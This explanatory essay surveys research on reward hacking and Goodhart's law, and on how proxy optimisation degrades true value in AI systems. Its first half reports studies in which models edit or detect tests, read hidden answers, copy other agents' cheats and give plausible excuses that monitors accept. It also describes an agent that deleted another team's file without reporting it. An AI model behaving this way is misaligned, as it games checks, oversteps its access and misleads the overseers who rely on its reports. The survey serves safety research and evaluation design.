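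The overseer can deal with the Sudoku case by demanding the full solution. A commenter on Arbital's article pointed out that other cases have no such remedy. With the hidden messages discussed earlier, someone who knows about a message can prove it exists, but an honest agent has no short proof that its output is clean. Similarly, plagiarism can be proved by producing the source, but there is no such simple way to prove originality. The overseer needs someone to produce the evidence against the work, which the agent has no incentive to do. Arbital also discusses showing the overseer the agent's thoughts, but the overseer would then have to understand how the agent thinks.

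### Tasks with no honest way to pass

Experimenters can make a task impossible to complete honestly and see what a model does. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written specification. For example, a correct function returns 2 for a certain input, but the altered test passes only if the function returns 3. The researchers told the model to follow the specification and, if the tests were flawed, to stop and explain why, so it could pass the tests only by cheating.

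Zhong and colleagues altered the tests for 349 repairs to real software projects from SWE-bench and 103 self-contained puzzles from LiveCodeBench. With one wrong value in the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the repairs but only 2.9% of the puzzles. In a second version of the repairs, the tests also contradicted each other. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of those, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%. Some models changed the tests despite an instruction not to, and others wrote code that behaved differently when the tests ran it.

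These tasks have no real solution, so the results can't show how often the same models cheat when honest work would succeed. They do show that many models exploit a loophole rather than admit failure. This seems to be partly because the models had no easy way to give up. When Zhong and colleagues let the models end a task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory repairs fell from 54% to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

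Zhong and colleagues also tested Claude models as overseers, asking them to identify cheating from records of the runs. The overseers caught 86–89% of the cheating on the puzzles. On the software repairs, the weaker overseer caught 42–50% and the stronger one 57–65%. In one case, the stronger overseer accepted an excuse about compatibility with older versions, although the task was to stop preferring the old version. In a large project, a plausible excuse is easy to write and much harder to check, as it was for the teacher with the copied essay.

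Newer models did no better on these tasks. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran four models released in 2026 on a sample from ImpossibleBench, and each model cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks.

Models also cheat on tasks that honest work can solve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, first tested its programming and AI research tasks on people and AI agents to check that the instructions were clear and to make cheating difficult. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models still altered scoring code or found the answers used to check their work. METR found that o3 cheated in 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks (cited in Roth, Samanta and colleagues, *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, 2026).

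METR argues that these models understood what users wanted, since they disavowed cheating when asked about it. If so, a better description of the task may not close the gap between proxy and true value, because a model may represent the true value well enough and still pursue the score.

In other tests, the models were less open about cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, without prompting any of them to cheat, and used a language model to look for actions that broke the rules. All five models cheated, and when the institute asked them about it afterwards, they described it as wrong in fewer than half of their answers, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

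In a study by Palisade Research, language models were told to beat a much stronger chess engine and given access to the code that ran the game. Winning was possible under the rules of chess but far beyond the models' ability. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) lists OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 among the reasoning models that gamed the set-up. The difficulty of winning did not protect against this, because exploiting the software takes very little skill at chess.

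### Whether difficulty itself raises cheating

To test the effect of difficulty, an experimenter has to make honest work harder without changing the loopholes. Thaman did this with tasks such as searching computer logs and speeding up slow programs. Each task had a standard version and a hard version with the same loopholes but two to ten times as much data, misleading extra files, and tighter limits on time and memory. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 actions on the standard version and 23 on the hard one.

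None of the 13 models cheated less on the hard version, and the average rate roughly doubled, from 4.6% to 9.2%. The rate for o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which never cheated on the standard version, cheated in 1.8% and 1.2% of hard runs. Neither of those two increases is statistically significant by itself, but the pattern across all the models is. The hard versions also had tighter time limits, so time pressure may explain some of the effect.

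Thaman also joined tasks into longer chains, and cheating rose sharply once a chain had five steps. The fifth step was the first that the model couldn't check, because the grader used hidden data. A score-seeking model has less reason to make an honest attempt when it can't tell whether the attempt will pass, so uncertainty may have a similar effect to difficulty.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth and colleagues varied the difficulty of simple games. They cut the number of guesses in Wordle, a word puzzle, from six down to two, and raised the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, from three up to seven. The models could also look through files that contained the answer and a flaw in the game's code. Cheating rose steadily with difficulty for most of the five models and most of the games.

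None of this difficulty came from NP-hardness. A short, well-known procedure solves the Tower of Hanoi in 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, so going from three disks to seven raises the minimum from 7 moves to 127. A model that knows the procedure has nothing to discover, but carrying it out is tedious, and tedium may be enough to make a loophole attractive.

The same study used Wordle to vary how hard it was to cheat. At the easiest setting the instructions gave the answer's location, and at the hardest the answer was encrypted and buried among decoy files. Cheating fell as the answer became harder to reach. Two models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, cheated every time at the easiest setting and never at the other five. Together with the results on game difficulty, this is good evidence that the relative difficulty of honest work and cheating affects whether models cheat, as the search example suggests.

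Models don't necessarily try honest work first. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth and colleagues left the reference solutions and hidden tests for 89 programming tasks in a folder that the models could open. Models opened it more often on tasks that took longer to solve. But in half of the runs where a model opened the folder, it first did so in the first quarter of the run, which is too early for many of these cases to have been a last resort.

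Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, found cheating that looked more like a last resort. They used everyday stories with no cheating in them to extract a pattern of internal activity that tracks how badly a task is going. On difficult or impossible programming tasks, this signal rose over the steps before a model cheated. Reducing it moderately made one model, Qwen 3.6, cheat less, but reducing it further led the model to read failing tests as passing. In another model, GPT-OSS, the signal was no higher before cheating than in runs that failed honestly, so it can't fully explain the cheating.

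Some results seem to suggest the opposite. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on impossible versions of easy software repairs than on impossible versions of hard ones. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner built a similar test from puzzles with one incorrect test case (*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, 2026). The easy puzzles had one of the highest rates of cheating among their eight settings.

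These results are compatible with Thaman's. In both experiments, honest work could not pass however easy the original task was, so a harder task could not reduce its chance of passing. A harder task could make cheating more difficult, because cheating may require understanding a complicated program well enough to tamper with the right part. Zhong and colleagues offer much the same explanation.

However, models don't always cheat when they have no honest way to do well. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks. Judges ruled that the model's final answer was a cheat in 57.1% of their assessments across all the tasks. The rate was 82.5% for one kind of task, in which the same people or things appeared in both the training and test data, but only 16.3% for a task in which the data contained nothing to learn, so that no honest answer could do better than chance. Part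 of the gap comes from the scoring rules. Models often looked at the answers in the impossible task, but the judges didn't count this as cheating if the final submission didn't use them. Even so, many models submitted a poor result when they could have got a good one by cheating.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) suggests that models may be most likely to cheat on tasks at the edge of their ability. Eight models attempted twenty programming tasks three times each, and more of the models tended to try to cheat on the tasks with the most variable scores. This is only rough evidence because there were so few runs. The pattern would make sense if models cheat when they are competent enough to find a loophole but can't reliably pass honestly.

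### Making only the loophole harder

The search example implies that designers should make cheating harder without changing the task. In Thaman's experiments, moving the grader's files out of reach, checking each step and tightening the rules for acceptable output cut the average rate of cheating from 6.5% to 0.8%. The models still completed 82.8% of tasks successfully, compared with 83.2% before.

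Blocking loopholes can also make models worse at the intended task. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the ordinary, solvable tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored performance on those tasks. It also stopped the models that had cheated by editing the tests, but not those that wrote code to recognise them.

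Those defences were ordinary access controls, and each one addressed a known loophole. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes how the security company Dreadnode used instructions to discourage a known loophole, running 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no instruction about cheating, 37.1% of the successful runs involved cheating. Under the strictest instructions, the rate of cheating across all runs fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the computers that ran the test. Four models cheated more with instructions than without them.

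A loophole also becomes much easier to exploit once anyone has found it. Suppose 1,000 copies of the system in the search example make 100 tries each. Each copy has only about a 1% chance of finding a loophole, but the chance that at least one copy finds one is over 99.99%. If the copies share their work, they can then all use it.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that AI agents copy one another's cheating. His 17 experiments used six models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejection was a weak deterrent, since 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with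 2% of the others.

So a designer who estimates how hard a loophole is for one agent to find may badly underestimate the risk from a group. Honest solutions can also spread through a shared record, but a solution to one problem often doesn't solve the next. A trick that fools the checker may work on everything it checks. Vaid's agents carried the habit of cheating over to new problems. Among those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

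### Models that rarely cheat

Models facing the same tasks cheat at very different rates, so the relative difficulty of cheating can't be the only thing that determines how often they do it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so the rates can differ widely even between models from one company.

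Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a Gray Swan example in which an agent had to free space in file storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Finding this shortcut took no ingenuity, so a model that avoids such shortcuts presumably does so because of how its developer trained it, not because it failed to find them.

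OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places on Gray Swan's list. Their strongest models are among the most capable, so a greater ability to find loopholes doesn't have to mean more cheating. But in 2025 Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on the impossible software repairs, although newer Claude models already cheated less than an older one.

Training can also increase cheating. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. The one trained mainly on examples cheated in 0.6% of runs, and the one trained by reinforcement learning cheated in 13.9%. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the rate of cheating rose by between 32% and 170%. The models in a pair may differ in other ways, but the increase is what one would expect from the search example.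 If a model finds loopholes more often than solutions during training, it will get more practice at using the loopholes.

How often some models cheat depends heavily on their instructions. On the LiveCodeBench puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under one of the looser prompts and 1% of the time under the strictest. The loosest prompt told the model both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, so some of the behaviour that Zhong and colleagues counted as cheating may have been an attempt to obey a contradictory request. The strictest prompt did not have this ambiguity, and o3 still cheated on 33% of the puzzles.

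A designer usually can't name the loophole in advance, so a general warning is the most realistic instruction. In the Terminal Bench experiments, a general warning against unintended solutions cut the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 34.5% to 15.9%, and telling the model not to open solutions or tests cut it to zero. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the general warning raised the rate from 47.7% to 59.8%, and the model still opened the forbidden folder in 16.3% of runs when the instructions named it. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt about producing valid results lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points.

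A model that rarely cheats on one test may cheat often on another. Roth and colleagues ran the same four recent models on EvilGenie, another test of cheating at programming, and none cheated on more than 2% of its tasks, although all four cheated on most of the impossible ones. GLM-5.2 opened the forbidden folder most often but cheated least on the impossible tasks. Tests also differ in what they count as cheating. In one Terminal Bench run where it was given no warning, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution, said so in its report and offered to redo the work without it. The benchmark counted this as cheating, but a user might not have minded.

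Even a strong tendency to refuse loopholes may not prevent cheating on a hard task. Suppose the system in the search example recognises loopholes and rejects 99% of those it finds, deciding independently each time. Because loopholes are 100 times as common as real solutions, it will accept a loophole about as often as it finds a real solution, so it will cheat about half the time. If real solutions become ten times rarer, it will cheat about 91% of the time, even though it still rejects 99% of the loopholes it finds.

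A system that rejected every loophole would never cheat, however hard the task. Real models probably fall between this case and one in which each decision to cheat is independent, because their decisions are linked. In the Wordle experiments, a model that had cheated in one game almost always cheated again in later games of the same run. Developers therefore can't tell just from a low rate of cheating on short, easy tasks whether a model consistently refuses loopholes or hasn't yet met enough of them.

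## How true value changes as optimisation gets stronger

Someone who relies on computational hardness for safety can accept that a bounded optimiser will greatly raise its proxy score, as long as the search stops before serious harm begins. Whether it stops in time depends on how the true value changes as the proxy score rises.

### When the proxy leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a designer who cares about several features of the world but gives the system a proxy that includes only some of them. The designer prefers more of every feature, but resources are limited, so beyond some point the system can raise one feature only by lowering another.

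Their example is a service that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four features, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. If those two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, the total is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, with every feature at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero.

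Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the system settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every feature outside the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the system could lower that feature further and use the freed resources to increase the proxy. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising the proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level, however low. The first, which they call compactness, is that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that some omitted feature can fall far enough.

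In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong. He describes a world where true value is happiness x plus beauty y, and the proxy is x alone. Neither feature can go below zero, and resources limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ to 20. Maximising happiness gives x = 4.25 and y = 0. If both features started at 3, true value falls from 6 to 4.25, but if both started at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't by itself imply that maximising the proxy makes things worse. It is too strong because it excludes every measure of true value that has a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can fail in such worlds too.

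Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best possible state contains more than the minimum of some feature that the proxy omits. Maximising the proxy then fails to reach a best state. *Actual Balance* holds if the present state has more than the minimum of some omitted feature, and every possible state with the minimum of that feature is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then gives a worse result than doing nothing. In the example, Actual Balance holds if both features start at 3 but not if they start at 2.

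Actual Balance seems plausible for many real proxies. Neth imagines a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department might gain by accepting slightly less significant papers, but no number of worthless papers would make up for losing significance altogether. The condition also requires only that the true value rank states from better to worse.

All these results concern a system that eventually gets as close as possible to the proxy's maximum, so they don't refute the view that hardness would prevent that. In the recommendation example, the total drops back to its starting value of 16 only when the proxy reaches 99% of its maximum. In Neth's example with both features starting at 3, this happens at 94%. A system that could reach only 88% of the maximum, like the best efficient method for splitting quarrelling staff, would leave people better off than at the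 start in both cases.

That calculation assumes the system sacrifices no more of the omitted features than it needs to. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a system that may destroy a large amount of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy. The true value can then fall at once, and the only safe response is to switch the system off immediately. A system optimising the proxy has no reason to avoid such waste, and a weak optimiser may be more wasteful than a strong one.

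Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding fixed the features that the proxy omits, or updating the proxy as the world changes. If the designer does both, and always chooses a proxy that trades the features that currently matter least for those that matter most, the system reaches the best possible state. Neth replies that this requires measuring every feature and how much it matters, and that a designer who could do that would have little need for a proxy.

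### Why the tail of the error matters

A proxy can also include everything that matters but measure it with error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the proxy as U = V + error, where V is the true value, and study how V changes as someone selects a smaller and smaller top fraction ranked by U.

If an option scores 10 points above average, the excess could come equally from value and error, or almost entirely from one of them. If both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the likelihood of a deviation x is proportional to e^(−x²/2). An even split then has a relative likelihood of e⁻²⁵, and a split of 0 and 10 has e⁻⁵⁰. The even split is about 70 billion times as likely, so a very high score is good evidence of a very good option.

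Now suppose each part has a heavy tail, with a likelihood that falls as 1/x⁴ from x = 1. The even split of 5 and 5 has a relative likelihood of 1/390,625, while a split of 1 and 9 has 1/6,561, which is about 60 times as likely. One part now accounts for nearly all of an extreme score. If the error has a much heavier tail than the value, that part is nearly always the error, so strong selection picks the options with the largest errors rather than those with the highest true value.

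El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out several cases in which V is spread evenly between 0 and 1. As selection gets stricter, the average V of the selected options rises and then levels off if the error has an exponential tail. If the error has a power-law tail like the one above, the average rises and then falls back towards 0.5, the average for random choice.

True value can start to fall under weak optimisation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, for small power-law errors, selecting a smaller fraction of the options than roughly √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true value. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half of the options, and with 0.99 it is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Taking the best of n samples is roughly the same as selecting the top 1/n, so these limits correspond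 to about 2, 7 and 100 samples, and no complexity barrier prevents a computer from drawing that many.

If the errors are independent of the value, strong selection can lose the gains from weaker selection, but it can't do worse on average than random choice, because a better option is at least as likely as a worse one to pass any given threshold. Selection can do worse than chance only if large overestimates are more common among bad options.

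El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case of that kind in which the average value of the top scorers falls without limit, even though the errors average zero at every level of value. They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users come to like whatever they have already seen, an effect that the measure of satisfaction underestimated. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, measured and real satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest measured satisfaction had a real satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

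Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the theory to errors that depend on the value. If value and error jointly follow bell curves and the value varies more than the error, the dependence makes little difference. The result is what they call benign, because the average true value of the top scorers keeps rising even as the correlation between the proxy U and the true value V among them shrinks to zero.

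In their other case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the value is close to its minimum of zero. Without selection, the average value is 1. Among options that score above 10, it is about 0.01 if the likelihood of an error of size x falls as 1/x³, and about 0.001 if it falls as 1/x⁴. The lighter tail is worse here because errors that large then occur only when the value is even closer to zero. A designer therefore has to know both how heavy the tail is and how errors and values are related among very high-scoring options, which people have seen least.

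### Curves measured on language models

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model to stand in for the true value. They used it to label the better answer in each pair, then trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. When they optimised a language model against each proxy, the gold score rose and later fell.

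Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the default. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score followed

R = d(a − bd), with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here a sets how fast the gain rises at first, and b sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data on up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b.

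The position of the peak depends heavily on b. The table shows the gain for two illustrative proxies, both with a = 1.

| Samples | KL divergence (nats) | Gain if b = 0.25 | Gain if b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 | 1.04 |
| 150 | 4 | 1.00 (peak) | 1.60 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 0.66 | 2.16 |
| 24 million | 16 | 0 | 2.40 |
| 200 billion | 25 | −1.25 | 2.50 (peak) |

With b = 0.25, true value peaks at about 150 samples, which a developer could easily exceed. With b = 0.1, it peaks at about 200 billion. A single machine drawing one sample per second would take more than 6,000 years to draw that many for one question. No real sampler would reach that peak, and one that stopped at 60,000 samples would already have 86% of the possible gain.

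This second case is good evidence that a computational limit can prevent Goodhart failure. But the limit exists because sampling is a weak search method. The proxy is easy to score and nothing in the example makes it NP-hard to maximise, so a stronger search method could remove the protection.

Reinforcement learning is such a method. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each step starts from the behaviour the previous one produced. If that pattern continued, going from 10 nats to 25 would take only about 1.6 times as many steps, whereas sampling would need about three million times as many samples. OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and OpenAI hoped to go much further with better methods.

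The curve for reinforcement learning had a different form, R = d(a − b ln d), with its own values of a and b. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that the same form fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgments of the answers as the gold standard. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the rise and fall of true value as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

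### What hardness changes

If scoring an answer became a thousand times slower, a sampler with the same computing budget could score only a thousandth as many answers, but the best of 150 would be the same answer with the same true value. Hardness therefore changes how much computing a developer needs to apply a given amount of optimisation pressure, but not the amount of pressure at which true value peaks for that search method.

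For sampling, each extra nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples, so a thousand times as much compute adds about 7 nats. With b = 0.25, a system that takes the best of 60 samples reaches 3.1 nats, just short of its peak. With 60,000 samples, it reaches 10 nats and has lost a third of its best gain. It avoided this loss at 60 samples only because it used little compute.

The peak in true value can move if the search method changes. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence than sampling to reach its peak and to overshoot it, so they warn against using KL to compare methods. The peak would also come sooner, and be lower, if a hard-to-optimise proxy led the system to search mainly among easy loopholes.

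A better proxy can move the peak further out. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much pressure a given amount of preference data can support. Suppose a developer has M comparisons between answers, a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given question, and the true rewards of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They proved that a system with KL divergence K from its default can gain at most

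σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K exceeds ln(pM), more optimisation pressure can't raise this limit, because the comparisons contain too little information about which answers are best. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing K in step with ln(pM). A larger K risks over-optimising the proxy, and a smaller one misses possible gains.

They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, much larger than the 2022 one. They trained proxies on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and took the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score closely followed √(ln M), although for the smallest proxy ln M fitted about as well. Either way, the score rises slowly with more data. Across this range, M grew 500-fold while √(ln M) grew only from about 2.5 to 3.6.

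Because KL divergence under sampling also grows with the logarithm of n, the recommended number of samples rises roughly in proportion to M. A developer with ten times as much computing power for sampling would need about ten times as many comparisons to use it well. Computing power has recently grown several-fold each year, and the number of human judgements is unlikely to grow as fast.

Collecting fresh judgements during training also helps. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing training into k rounds and retraining the reward model for each raises the final gold score by b × d × ln k. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four.

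### Early stopping in small worlds

The 2023 paper *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* examined worlds small enough for a computer to find the best policy almost exactly, such as grids and trees. Its experiments produced 30,400 data points with varying amounts of optimisation pressure, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. In most of the others, even near-complete optimisation of the proxy didn't cause this kind of failure. The exact percentage doesn't carry over to real systems, because the proxies were random mixtures of the true reward and an unrelated one.

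The paper explains the pattern geometrically. Imagine a walker in a walled field who wants to get as far north as possible but has instructions to go as far north-east as possible. At first, every step north-east also takes the walker north. Then the walker reaches a wall that runs slightly south of east. Following it still gains some distance to the north-east but loses ground to the north. In the mathematical version, each point in the field stands for a policy, described by how often it takes each action in each situation, and the walls are the limits on what a policy can do.

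This gives a stopping rule for a developer who knows that the directions of the proxy and the true reward differ by at most an angle θ. Continuing is safe as long as each step earns at least sin θ times as much proxy reward as a step of the same length in the proxy's direction. For the walker, θ is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 0.71. If the wall runs 20 degrees south of east, a step along it is 65 degrees away from north-east and earns only 0.42 times as much as a step north-east, so the walker should stop at the wall.

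In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall in true reward. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world, because it stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall. The developer can apply it without measuring the true reward during training, but has to know θ beforehand. If the developer sets θ too small, the result may be as bad as with no rule.

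The rule stops the search when further proxy reward becomes hard to get, in the sense that a large change in behaviour brings only a small gain. This is different from computational hardness. With an NP-hard proxy, small changes in behaviour could still bring large gains in proxy reward long after true value had begun to fall.

### Sudden drops

The curves so far are smooth, which gives a developer some hope of noticing that the gains are shrinking. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found that the true reward can also fall suddenly when agents reach a certain level of capability. They trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulations: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid. They made the agents more capable through larger networks, longer training, finer control or better observations. The true reward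 fell for five of the proxies, and the fall was sudden for four of those.

In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true objective was to keep journeys short, and the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learnt to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learnt to keep the car stopped on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the cars already on the motorway no longer had to make room, but it made the average journey much longer because some people never reached their destinations.

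A developer who had tested only the small networks would have seen no sign of this. Parking on the slip road isn't a gradual extension of merging more smoothly, so the trend before the drop gave little warning. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends can't catch every failure of this kind. Monitoring the proxy score would not always have helped either. When they gave traffic agents finer control, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell.

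More capability wasn't always harmful. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded a pilot for surviving without shooting, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. More capable agents flew better and scored higher on both, although some found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level.

These agents were small by today's standards. Gao and colleagues saw no comparable drop when they compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. But they compared only two sizes, and an average over many questions can decline smoothly even if individual answers change abruptly.

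### Finding the peak in advance

Under the best-of-n law, a developer could measure the true value at low pressure, estimate a and b, and calculate where to stop. The successful prediction from 1,000 samples to 60,000 shows that this can work. But the estimated peak is very sensitive to b. With a = 1, raising b from 0.10 to 0.11 moves the peak from 200 billion samples to about 2.6 billion.

A small error in b does little harm if the true value follows a smooth curve, because the curve is flat near the top. If b is really 0.11 and the developer aims for the peak calculated from b = 0.10, the system still gets 99% of the best gain. The larger danger is that the curve changes form beyond the range of the measurements, as it did for Pan's agents. A heavy-tailed error could have the same effect, since a small sample may contain none of the enormous errors that dominate a large one.

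The method also requires measurements of the true value. In the language-model experiments, a gold model could score as many answers as the researchers wanted. Gao and colleagues point out that this setup omits the gap between what human judges approve and what people want. If judges prefer answers that only look correct, a developer relying on their verdicts will find the peak of apparent quality, but real quality may have started to fall much earlier.

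Neth considers a less demanding strategy, which is to optimise the proxy until the true value starts to fall, then stop and look for a better proxy. The developer only has to know whether the true value is rising or falling, but even that can be difficult if the damage is delayed or has several possible causes. The strategy also assumes that the system will let people switch it off. Stopping slightly too late does little harm if a chatbot is writing poor summaries, but with the agent that maintained an electricity grid, the first clear sign of a fall might be a blackout.

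Developers who use a quantiliser or a KL penalty face the same problem when they choose its strength, but they can at least start with little optimisation pressure and check the results before adding more.
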